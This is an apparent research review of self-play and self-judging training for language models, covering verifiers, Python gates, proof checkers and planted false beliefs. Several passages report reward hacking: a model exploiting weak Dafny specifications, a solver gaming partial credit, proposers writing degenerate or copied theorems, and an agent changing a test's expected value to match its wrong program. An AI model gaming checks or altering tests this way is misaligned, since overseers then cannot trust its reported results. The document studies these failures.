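*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a majority vote with a judge, called a verifier. One model serves as both solver and verifier, and the questions come from the MATH training set. The most common of 32 answers becomes the provisional label for each question. The verifier then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and the question stays in the training data only if the verifier approves more than half of those it checks.

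The verifier's training labels also come from the vote. It earns a reward for accepting solutions that reached the majority answer and for rejecting a solution that reached the least common answer. This can work if most majorities are right, because the verifier can learn signs of faulty reasoning on some questions and use them to reject a false majority on others. But if the model makes the same mistake on many questions, the verifier will learn to approve it.

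With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training, while it stayed at about 70% with voting alone. Part of this difference comes from discarding doubtful questions. CoVerRL also lets the model revise an answer that its verifier rejects, so the table gives accuracy before and after revision, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Voting alone, first answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
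|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The verifier was still far from reliable. During training with the smallest model, the share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from 22% to almost 50%. It rejected only about 5% of correct solutions.

A verifier can also fail by rejecting everything. Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier method for training a model to verify and revise its answers. With the Llama model, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. They explain that solutions reaching the majority answer tend to be alike, while wrong answers vary widely, so the verifier learned much more about what to reject than about what to accept. An imbalance in the labels adds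 to the risk, because if four in five training examples are labeled "incorrect", a verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time.

CoVerRL uses equal numbers of examples to accept and reject, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right only 50% of the time. It also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. The verifier also needs extended reasoning. Without it, the verifier's responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to little more than a verdict within 100 training steps.

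### Training the judge alongside a proposer

*J-Zero* also covers open-ended tasks. Its proposer looks for tasks that the solver does badly on, and the solver trains on the tasks where the judge's scores varied most across answers. The judge also trains in every round, on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer is ranked above the proposer's answer to the same task. In the other half, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is ranked above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

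The rankings don't depend on the judge's own scores, so they can correct its biases, but only if the rankings are right. As an outside check, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers in each pair. In the first round, the solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but the assembled answer beat the single attempt only 21.1% of the time. Going by Opus's verdicts, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels were correct. The assembled answers won most comparisons from the fourth round onwards and later won roughly 70% to 80%, while the solver's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

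The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base after training, with the best result from up to ten rounds.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| J-Zero with an unchanging judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a judge that also trains | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Most of the gain didn't require training the judge. J-Zero's judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is built to score answers, so it brings in outside information even though the method needs no new data. Training the judge helped most on open-ended tasks and in later rounds, after progress with a fixed judge had stopped. Other models score the open-ended benchmarks, so part of the gain there could come from answers that are more convincing rather than better. The gain on checkable tasks is harder to explain that way, but it was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,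 which rose only from 44.13 to 46.02.

### Using a hint instead of a verdict

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. Their proposer writes a question together with a hint, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without. The proposer's reward, before penalties for long hints and repeated questions, measures how much less likely the hint makes the solver's unaided answer:

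δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. If the hint adds no information for the solver, δ is close to zero. DPO then trains the solver to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so it learns to give such answers without the hint. The training data include only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint with a very large effect may reveal the solution.

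The method assumes that the hint improves the answer. Suppose the solver would correctly answer 45 to the digit question, but the hint says that the numbers may start with zero. The hint makes 45 less likely, which earns the proposer a reward. If the solver follows the hint, training favours 55. The error term in the paper's theoretical guarantee grows with the number of pairs like this, in which the hinted answer is worse.

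After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen model improved from 7.2% to 12.4% on the 2025 AIME but became slightly worse at open-ended chat. In the *J-Zero* comparison, G-Zero raised the average score on checkable tasks by about 2.5 points for each of two Qwen models, but its performance declined after two rounds. The hint avoids the problem of an easily fooled judge, but the gains so far are small.

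### How close self-judgement comes to true answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training on a model's own judgements with training on true answers. They used liar-and-truth-teller puzzles like those in the TTRL experiments, each with one exact solution. The set of puzzles was fixed, with no proposer adding new ones. The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable, and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. They discarded the answers in between and trained the model on the rest with DPO.

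In a more elaborate setup, the judge explained what was wrong with an answer and the model revised it. A pair of versions entered the training data when the judge rejected one and accepted the next. The table gives accuracy after one round of training, using the best threshold for each model.

| Gemma 3 model | Untrained | Repeated verdicts | Feedback and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
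| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 12-billion-parameter model scored within a point of the same model trained on true answers, but the smallest model barely improved. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong.

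Before training, the 4-billion-parameter judge was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given 50 of each, it accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. Its pass rate of 47% was nevertheless close to the true accuracy of 50%. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right answers and only 9 of the wrong ones. Self-judgement therefore doesn't always make a judge easier to fool, although this test didn't measure whether the solver's new mistakes had become more convincing.

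Repeating the process brought smaller gains. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.1%, below the 46.6% it reached after a single round with true answers. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. As with majority voting, the model mostly became more consistent on puzzles it already solved some of the time.

The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 examples from a broader collection of reasoning problems, some of which had no answer that a program could check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

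## Does running code stop the collapse, and at which point in the loop?

A Python interpreter can compute the answer to a problem without relying on the model's own answers. The earlier digit question, for example, can be written as a loop over the numbers from 100 to 999 that counts those whose digits add up to 9. Python returns 45, even if most of the solver's samples are 55. Running a program can also show that it crashes or never finishes, which makes it useless as a training problem. A self-play system can therefore use code to supply the answers, screen the problems, or both.

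### What Python does in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues use Python for both jobs. A proposed program and its input enter the training data if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output on a second run. These conditions form a *gate*, a rule that decides which proposed problems the solver may train on. Python's output then completes the task, which comes in one of three types:

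- In *deduction*, the type described earlier, the solver predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that produces the right output.
- In *induction*, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further examples that the solver has not seen.

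Python checks every part of an induction task except the description. A misleading description can confuse the solver, but the hidden examples still determine the reward. The test for repeatable output can also miss programs whose output varies. A program that flips a coin gives the same result twice half the time, and one that prints today's date will almost always pass.

Python's answer is right only for the program it runs. If the proposer writes a loop that starts at 0 instead of 100, Python returns 55. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) examines answer keys that inherit a false belief in this way.

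Training began with a single program that returned its input. A Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2.

*CompassPlay* reruns the method with the 7-billion-parameter coding model and three random seeds. The average rose from 46.6 to 56.9 on coding benchmarks and from 40.5 to 47.7 on mathematics. In a single run that trained only the solver, the scores were 55.0 and 48.0. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on tasks with true answers rather than from learning to choose the tasks.

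Python screened the tasks and supplied the answers in every run, so these results show that a loop using Python for both can work, but not which use matters more.

### Separating the gate from the answer key

*Survive or Collapse*, by Pu, Weng and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied the two uses of Python independently. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of Python programs that it also wrote, for up to 700 steps. Each run had three settings:

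- The solver's reward came either from Python's output or from *self-consistency*, meaning agreement among the solver's own answers.
- The proposer's reward for suitable difficulty likewise drew either on the true outputs or on the solver's agreement.
- The gate was on or off. When it was on, a program had to run within ten seconds and give the same output twice.

Three settings with two options each give eight combinations. Pu and colleagues tested all four without the gate and three of the four with it.

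Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly. With the gate on, its accuracy rose to 67–71%, even when both rewards came from self-consistency. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, including the one where both rewards used Python's true outputs. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training problems determines whether self-play is stable, and that better rewards can't replace a strict gate.

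The success of self-consistency behind a gate fits the earlier results on majority voting, in which training strengthens the right answer when it is already the most common one. If the same thing happened here, the model probably already gave the right output more often than any other for many of the programs. Some of its initial failures may then have come from inconsistent or badly presented answers.

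### How an ambiguous program defeats a true reward

The collapse with a true reward is harder to explain, because a wrong answer key can't be the cause in the usual sense. Pu and colleagues attribute this collapse to programs that have no single correct output.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that prints a random whole number from 1 to 8. Python runs it once and records a 3. Even a solver that reasons perfectly about the program cannot predict the 3. If it spreads its guesses evenly, about one in eight matches, and the update makes 3 more likely even though the next run could just as easily print a 6.

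Absolute Zero's reward formula, 1 − *p*, gives the proposer about 0.875 for the random program, but only 0.5 for a sound program whose output the solver predicts correctly half the time. The random program earns more because the formula treats it as a hard problem that the solver can sometimes solve. Vote-labelled loops reward the proposer for ambiguous questions for the same reason.

Randomness is only one source of ambiguity. Python can print the members of a set in a different order each time it starts, and a printed object may include its memory address. A program that crashes has no output to predict. The gate removes most of these cases before either role can earn a reward from them.

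This explains why the solver may learn nothing from training on true outputs, but it doesn't fully explain a fall from 14% to below 1%. For that, the solver would have to learn a habit from rewards for lucky guesses that also fails on ordinary programs. One such habit would be always answering with an error message, which the solver could learn if broken programs came to dominate the training data.

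### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues then made the gate unreliable. It still admitted every valid program, but also admitted each invalid one with a fixed probability, the *leak rate*. The table gives accuracy on output prediction, which the model was practising, and on a broader test that also included easier problems and other kinds of task.

| Leak rate | Output prediction | Broader test |
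|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% | 61.9% |
| 5% | 66.8% | – |
| 20% | 65.1% | – |
| 40% | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| 70% | – | 30.5% |

The first sign of collapse appeared on the training problems, where the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy grew from 16 to 44 points at a leak rate of 5%. Accuracy on the test problems hardly changed at that rate. As the leak rate rose from 20% to 40%, the model lost almost all its ability to predict outputs. Its average score on the broader test at 40% was still slightly above the starting level of about 31%, so anyone looking only at that average would have missed the collapse.

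The share of bad problems in the training data depends on both the gate's leak rate and how many bad problems the proposer writes. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid and the gate admits 20% of those, about 17% of the admitted programs are invalid. If the proposer drifts until nine in ten of its programs are invalid, the same leak rate produces a training set that is 64% invalid.

Pu and colleagues use this feedback to explain why their loop was less tolerant of errors than theory for fixed problems suggests. They cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that training with a noisy checker becomes harmful only when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Even at a leak rate of 40%, the gate was far from that point because it admitted all the valid programs. But the comparison is loose, because the proof concerns errors in checking answers, while the gate makes errors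 in admitting problems.

Pu and colleagues also tried keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak. This run stayed close to the strict one until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy on output prediction was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Either a late leak does more damage than an early one, or results vary considerably between runs, which would make the thresholds in the table less exact than they look.

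Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving much. Late in training, less than 1% of what the proposer wrote entered the training data. In the run with true rewards for both roles, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps, more slowly while it reused stored problems until about step 440, and then hardly at all. Loosening the gate didn't help, because most of the rejected problems were too easy or too hard for the solver, and the looser gate only let in broken ones.

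Even on valid programs, a solver could still earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, as in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. If the gated self-consistency run also ran short of suitable new problems, it may have avoided collapse partly because it had little left to train on. A longer run with a steady supply of valid new programs would test whether the gate itself makes self-consistency safe.

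### Why the gated loop is not a closed one

In the gated runs with self-consistency rewards, Python ran every proposed program twice and discarded those that failed, though it never gave the solver an answer. The interpreter still provided outside information, but at a different point in the loop, so the result is not evidence that a model can safely screen its own problems. R-Quest is not evidence of this either, because it learned from a much stronger model how to reject invalid questions.

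Combining a Python gate with a self-consistency reward also has limited practical value. In output prediction, the run that validates a program also produces its correct output, so a developer has no reason to discard that output and take a vote among the solver's answers instead. The finding would be more useful in a field where an outside check can show that a problem is sound but can't supply the answer.

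### What happened in a language without ambiguity

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language to see whether the collapse depended on the quirks of Python. An expression such as MAX(x, NEG(y)) takes two whole numbers and returns a single whole number. The language has 15 operators, no random numbers and no text, so an accepted expression has exactly one output for each input. The model had not seen the language in earlier training. The gate evaluated each expression on 25 pairs of inputs and rejected it if any pair caused an error, such as division by zero.

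| Configuration | Python programs | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | about 53% |
| Gate on | 67% to 71% | about 60% |
| Gate off, true reward for the solver | below 1% | about 53% |
| Gate off, self-consistency for the solver, true reward for the proposer | below 1% | 38% |
| Gate off, self-consistency for both | below 1% | 18% |

Without a gate, the outcome now depended on the solver's reward. Runs with a true reward stayed at their starting level, while runs with a self-consistency reward got worse. This contradicts the paper's general claim that no reward is enough without the gate, at least if "enough" means enough to avoid collapse. Pu and colleagues explain that the language itself serves as a gate, because it can't express an ambiguous program.

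That explanation is plausible, and the contrast is the best evidence that ambiguity caused the collapse with true rewards on Python code. But the two settings also differ in the range of possible answers and in how much the model had already learned. The runs with a true reward didn't improve without the gate either. It's unclear whether the gate helped them, because the rise from 53% to 60% is within the margin of error, which is about eight points for each score on a test of only 150 expressions.

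The small language also weakens one of the paper's more striking claims, the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. When the solver trained on self-consistency on Python code without a gate, a proposer that could see the true outputs led to a faster collapse than one that couldn't. Pu and colleagues argue that such a proposer concentrates on clean problems, where the solver can quickly become consistent whether or not its answers are right.

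Both Python runs ended below 1%, so the paradox is about how fast the solver failed. In the small language, the run whose proposer had access to the truth ended at 38%, and the other ended at 18%. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test expressions, but each figure comes from only one run. Giving the proposer true information may therefore speed up a collapse in one setting and limit it in another.

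### What a proof checker adds

Wilf and colleagues tested how much a proof checker contributes to self-play in PSV, where Verus checks Rust code against its specification.

PSV used a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters. It began with the specifications of 274 existing problems and never trained on human-written solutions. In each round, the solver made ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checked them. The system then showed the proposer some of these specifications, marked as easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver had succeeded, and prompted it to write new ones at each level. Each round of training started from the solver's original weights, so errors could pass from round to round only through the data.

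The table gives the share of problems each system solved on its first attempt. PSV began with the Dafny2Verus set, and the other two sets were new to it.

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier system that uses worked examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on verified solutions, no new problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PSV without checking the solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
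| PSV | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

When Wilf and colleagues trained on every solution, right or wrong, accuracy roughly halved. Adding the new problems was then barely better than training on the original ones alone. The loss was large, but not a collapse like the one seen with Python, perhaps because the solver restarted from its original weights in every round.

Removing the check on the problems, by contrast, increased computation but didn't reduce the solver's accuracy. Only 47.7% of the new specifications were valid, so without a filter the solver needed 2.1 times as much computation for its attempts. Accuracy didn't suffer because Verus can't accept a solution to a specification that doesn't compile, and PSV trains only on accepted solutions.

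This is consistent with the experiments by Pu and colleagues, in which removing the gate was disastrous, because their invalid problems could earn rewards. An ambiguous Python program still produces rewards when some guesses match the recorded output, whereas a malformed specification produces none. A separate gate is therefore essential if invalid problems can earn rewards, but it only saves computation if the check on the answers already prevents that.

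### What a proof leaves open

A proof guarantees that the code meets its specification, but the specification may not describe the intended task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified code in Dafny, another language with a built-in proof checker. The problems came from a fixed data set, so this wasn't self-play. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

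Some of that improvement came from the model exploiting flaws in the specifications. One problem was meant to be about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only a result of zero or more. The model returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted the proof. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan examined the outputs for only five problems, too few to show how often the model exploited such flaws.

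Tan then selected problems with more faithful specifications from a larger collection and trained again. The reward peaked at only 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The new problems were also harder and the answer format had changed, so the difference between the two runs can't measure how much of the first result came from unfaithful specifications. The risk is greater in self-play because the proposer writes the specifications. Rewarding difficulty discourages the most trivial ones but can't ensure that the rest are useful. A specification can also contain contradictory input conditions, and if no input can satisfy them, a checker will accept any code.

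Partial credit can also weaken an outside check, even when the check itself is correct. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes self-play on physics problems in which a simulator supplied the true motion and the solver earned more for answers closer to it. On one type of task, the average reward was 0.373 even though no answer was exactly right in 100 rounds. The solver had learned to give safe answers, such as a starting velocity of zero, that were often close enough to earn partial credit.

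### When every proof is valid but the problems are useless

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play with Lean, a proof checker for mathematics, over much longer runs than most earlier work. Its system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. Both the proposer and the solver start as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs.

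For each unproved theorem, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at both, and Lean checks every proof. The solver learns only from valid proofs. The proposer gets a higher reward for theorems the solver rarely proves, and no reward for theorems the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of the batch.

With this reward alone, the proposer's theorems degenerated. More than 80% ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. An "or" statement is true if any part of it is true, so the proposer can combine a provable claim with irrelevant ones. The result is hard to read and awkward to prove, but proving it teaches little about the original theorem.

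Bailey and colleagues therefore added a *Guide*, a third copy of the model that scores each new theorem. It gives points for relevance to the target and deducts them for complicated conclusions and unnecessary assumptions. If a conclusion is too convoluted, the score is zero. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long as the targets and had about as many "or" statements.

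The effect on the solver was smaller than the change in the problems might suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of theorems proved so far and estimated where each would level off:

- With the Guide, the estimated limit was 67.1%.
- Without it, the limit was 65.5%. The estimates themselves can vary by about 1.1 points, but the run with the Guide was ahead throughout.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems, with no proposer, had a limit about 7 points below that of the full system.

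Self-play did better than training without it, even with degenerate problems. Problem quality affected how much the solver gained, while Lean kept false proofs out of the solver's training data.

Two further comparisons show that the proposer needs some direction. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the proposer, the solver soon mastered all the problems it wrote, and improved more slowly than with a trained proposer, even one without the Guide. When they trained the proposer without showing it the target theorems or using the Guide, it wrote many difficult problems, but these gave no advantage over having no proposer.

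Checked proofs also don't prevent a loss of variety in the solver's answers. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so they either all succeeded or all failed. The proposer then earned almost no reward and stopped learning, and self-play did not improve the final result.

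After generating 6.3 million texts, the full system had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had trained on these same theorems for about 200 rounds and got credit for any it had proved even once. Besides Lean, the system relied on people to write most of the underlying mathematics problems and on an OpenAI model to remove theorems that looked impossible. The researchers also adjusted the Guide's instructions after reading what the proposer wrote.

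*CompassPlay* describes a different failure on the same 3,323 theorems. Its proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved, wrote a new one, and earned a reward if training on the new theorem would push the solver's parameters in a similar direction. The easiest way to earn the reward was to copy the theorem it saw, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought that share below 0.5%.

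The copying wasted effort but did not corrupt the solver. On average over the first 115 rounds, the run full of copies had proved 3.1 more target theorems than a run that rewarded only difficulty, and the run with the novelty measure had proved 13.6 more. Each figure comes from a single run and is small compared with the roughly 2,000 theorems that the better methods eventually proved.

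## Which false beliefs survive when running code supplies the answer key?

Python's output is a reliable answer key when the question is what a program returns, as in Absolute Zero's output-prediction tasks. It can be wrong when the question is in words and the model writes the program that computes the answer. Suppose a task asks how many of the numbers 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 and 2 are at most 7. The right answer is 5. A model that takes "at most 7" to mean "below 7" will write a program that counts only 3, 5 and 2. Python will run this program correctly, and the wrong answer, 3, will go into the answer key.

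*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, by Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, tests which false beliefs, meaning errors a model makes consistently, self-play removes. Qwen3-4B-Base serves as both proposer and solver. For each task, the proposer writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and an input. The solver sees the specification and the input but not the program, and answers eight times. A filter called the *pass band* keeps the task if between one and seven of the answers match the answer key. The model then trains only on matching solutions, at most two per task, which is simpler than GRPO.

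Chauhan and colleagues planted two errors by fine-tuning the model on examples, so that they would know in advance which errors to look for. One was misreading "at most". The other was counting positions from zero, so that "the 2nd smallest" means the third smallest. With a large set of examples, the model misread "at most" in 92% of its answers and "k-th smallest" in nearly all of them. With a small set, the figures were 75% and 99%.

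### Three gates between a belief and its correction

A task can directly correct a false belief only if it passes three gates:

- **The proposer must write a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer.** The list above contains 7, so the two readings give different counts. If the list were 3, 6, 5, 9, 8 and 2, both would give 4.
- **The key must differ from the belief's answer.** A key from the model's own program is 3, so training rewards the misreading. A correct key is 5.
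- **The solver must sometimes produce the key.** If all eight answers are 3, none matches a key of 5 and the pass band discards the task. If one answer is 5, that solution enters the training data.

### When the key repeats the mistake

The model's own program gave the answer that fits the misreading on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that Chauhan and colleagues checked. This was almost certain to happen, because fine-tuning had taught the model to write programs with this misreading. For comparison, they had the model from before fine-tuning write a second program from each specification, and used that program's output as the answer key. They also did a control run without tasks on either planted error.

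The table shows the share of correct answers after three rounds, on test questions where the two readings give different counts. The two runs in each pair differ only in their random seed.

| Run | Before self-play | Key from the model's own program | Control | Key from the original model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large set of examples, first run | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Large set, second run | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
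| Small set, first run | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Small set, second run | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Only the original model's answer key corrected the misreading, and it did so in all four runs. In the one run that continued for six rounds, 88% of answers were correct. The original model's programs worked on 88% to 94% of the tasks in the rounds checked and crashed on the rest. The crashes did no harm, because no solver answer matched an error message and the pass band removed those tasks.

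The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model and two seeds, and the correct share after three rounds ranged from 23% to 58%. The original model was also an unusually good source of keys, because the researchers knew it rarely made the planted error. A developer looking for unknown errors would have no such model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what an independent key can achieve.

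### Why a correct key can have no effect

The error about "the k-th smallest" shows the effect of the third gate. In the first round of one run, the original model's key was correct on 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task entered the training data because the solver almost never gave the right answer and so rarely matched a correct key. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, a set of eight includes a right answer only about 8% of the time, and if the chance is 0.1%, less than 1% of the time. After six rounds, the misreading still appeared in 96% of answers, down from 100%.

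GRPO has the same weakness. But here, unlike under majority voting, a rare correct answer would earn a reward if the solver ever produced one.

The model misread "at most" slightly less often, and that was enough for training to start correcting the error. In the run that reached 58%, the number of "at most" tasks entering the training data rose from 9 in the first round to 38, 76 and then 114. As correct answers became more common, more tasks passed the filter, and training on them produced more correct answers. The initial count was a poor predictor of how fast a run improved, though, since the other three runs started with 17 to 31 such tasks and improved more slowly.

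The pass band doesn't always permanently prevent a firmly held error from being corrected. In a separate run, the misreading of "k-th smallest" began to decline after only eight tasks about it had entered training, two of them with the wrong key. It fell to 61% of answers by the fifth round, and Chauhan and colleagues could not explain the decline. They suggest that more samples, hints or a demonstration from another model might start a correction sooner, but did not test this.

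### Errors about Python itself

Running code corrects errors much more effectively when they concern the programming language itself, because Python's behaviour then defines the right answer. The untrained model made two such errors that nobody had planted. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so it rounds 54.5 to 54, but the model usually answered 55. Python also rounds whole-number division down, so −7 divided by 2 gives −4, but the model often rounded towards zero and answered −3. It made a matching mistake with remainders.

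The solver saw the program in these tasks. The table gives the share of answers that showed each error after three rounds, in two runs.

| Answer key | Rounding error | Division error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Python's output | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Proposer's stated output, kept only if Python agrees | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| Proposer's stated output, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
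| Python's output, but no tasks that expose either error | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Python's output always passes the second gate on these tasks, and the model was already right often enough to pass the third. The unchecked key had a weaker and less consistent effect. On the first 60 tasks that exposed the rounding error, the proposer gave the right output 22 times, the output its error would produce 14 times, and something else 24 times. Some of the unchecked key's answers were therefore correct, unlike those in the key that repeated the "at most" misreading every time.

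The last row shows that an error can also weaken without any task that corrects it directly. The rounding error fell from 61% to 37% in one of those runs. Other errors can grow. Python refuses to convert the text "3.0" directly to a whole number, but the untrained model treated the conversion as valid in 14% of its answers. Although no part of the loop targeted this error, that share rose to between 19% and 38% in every version of the Python experiment, including those with true keys.

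### The wrong rule that replaced the old one

Correcting a false belief can damage answers that were already right. Suppose the list is 3, 6, 5, 8 and 2, and the question is again how many numbers are at most 7. The answer is 4 under either reading, because 7 isn't in the list. Chauhan and colleagues call such questions *neighbours* of the belief and tested 50 of them alongside the 100 questions on which the readings give different answers.

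Before self-play, between 1% and 7% of answers to the neighbour questions were too high. After three rounds with the original model's key, between 18% and 38% were too high. The model increasingly included the nearest number above the limit. In this example, that number is 8, and including it gives a count of 5. One solution listed the prices that are at most 16 as "4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17". The mistake was most common when the next number exceeded the limit by only 1, and it never occurred when the list had no number above the limit.

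In the six-round run, 88% of the model's answers to the main questions were correct, but its score on the neighbouring questions fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. Testing only the main questions would have made the correction look nearly complete.

One likely cause is that only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the proposer wrote in these runs had a list without the limit. On the others, the right rule gives the same count as a rule that continues to the nearest number at or above the limit. The filter also checks only final answers, and 95 of the 840 training solutions that the researchers could analyse listed a number above the limit but still reached the right total. The planted examples may have contributed too, since their lists always contained the limit. The experiment can't separate these causes.

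A similar rule appeared for remainders. In Python, the remainder of −92 divided by 9 is 7, which is the model's old answer, −2, plus 9. The remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, but after training with Python's output, the model often added 9 there too. When a negative number divided evenly like this, the model answered with the divisor 29% to 38% of the time, up from 10%. This error also became more common in one run without corrective tasks, so those tasks can't be its only cause. For rounding, a wrong replacement rule appeared in only one of the two runs.

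### A proposer that doesn't write the missing cases

Training on neighbouring tasks as well is an obvious remedy, but the fine-tuned proposer did not write them. When Chauhan and colleagues prompted it for "at most" tasks in which the limit is missing from the list, none of the 2,061 tasks they could check were of this kind. The original model, given the same prompts for one round, wrote such tasks 27% of the time, so the planted examples caused the complete failure.

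Both models also often left the limit in the list and changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". With that change, the right answer for the list 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 and 2 is 3. An independent program that follows the specification also returns 3, so a correct key now rewards the same answer as the misreading. In other tasks, the specification wrongly stated that the limit did not appear in the list, which left the task without a clear answer.

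The researchers found this problem only after the runs. They had identified neighbours as tasks on which the two programs' outputs agreed, which they expected only when the limit was absent. One run trained on 54 to 88 of the faulty tasks per round. The two runs with these prompts reached only 14% and 10% correct answers on the main questions after three rounds, partly because they included fewer corrective tasks. It is still unknown whether real neighbours would prevent the wrong rule. A short script could have caught the problem by checking whether each list contained its limit, and the paper recommends inspecting inputs this way.

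### Do more tests or a second program help?

Extra tests add little independent checking if the same model writes them. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write tasks for a tool-using agent, each with a checking program, an example solution and three examples of failure. A task entered the training data only if the checking program accepted the solution and rejected the failures. About 5% of tasks passed. The method raised the model's average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%.

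One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts by hand and found that requiring the failure examples had eliminated false rewards in this small sample. Many attempts still failed because of incomplete instructions, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The filter compares pieces of code with each other, not with the instruction, so a model that misreads "at most" could write a solution, a checking program and failure examples that are all consistent with its misreading.

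Software testing shows the same dependence outside training. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had each model write tests for its own programs. When a model wrote the tests after the code in the same conversation, they caught about 14% of the faults. When it was given only the task description in a new conversation, its tests caught 25%. Hiding the code helped, but the tests still missed most of the faults.

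Larger models can also adjust a test to fit their mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that AI agents had submitted and that failed independent tests. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one case, the model Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output.

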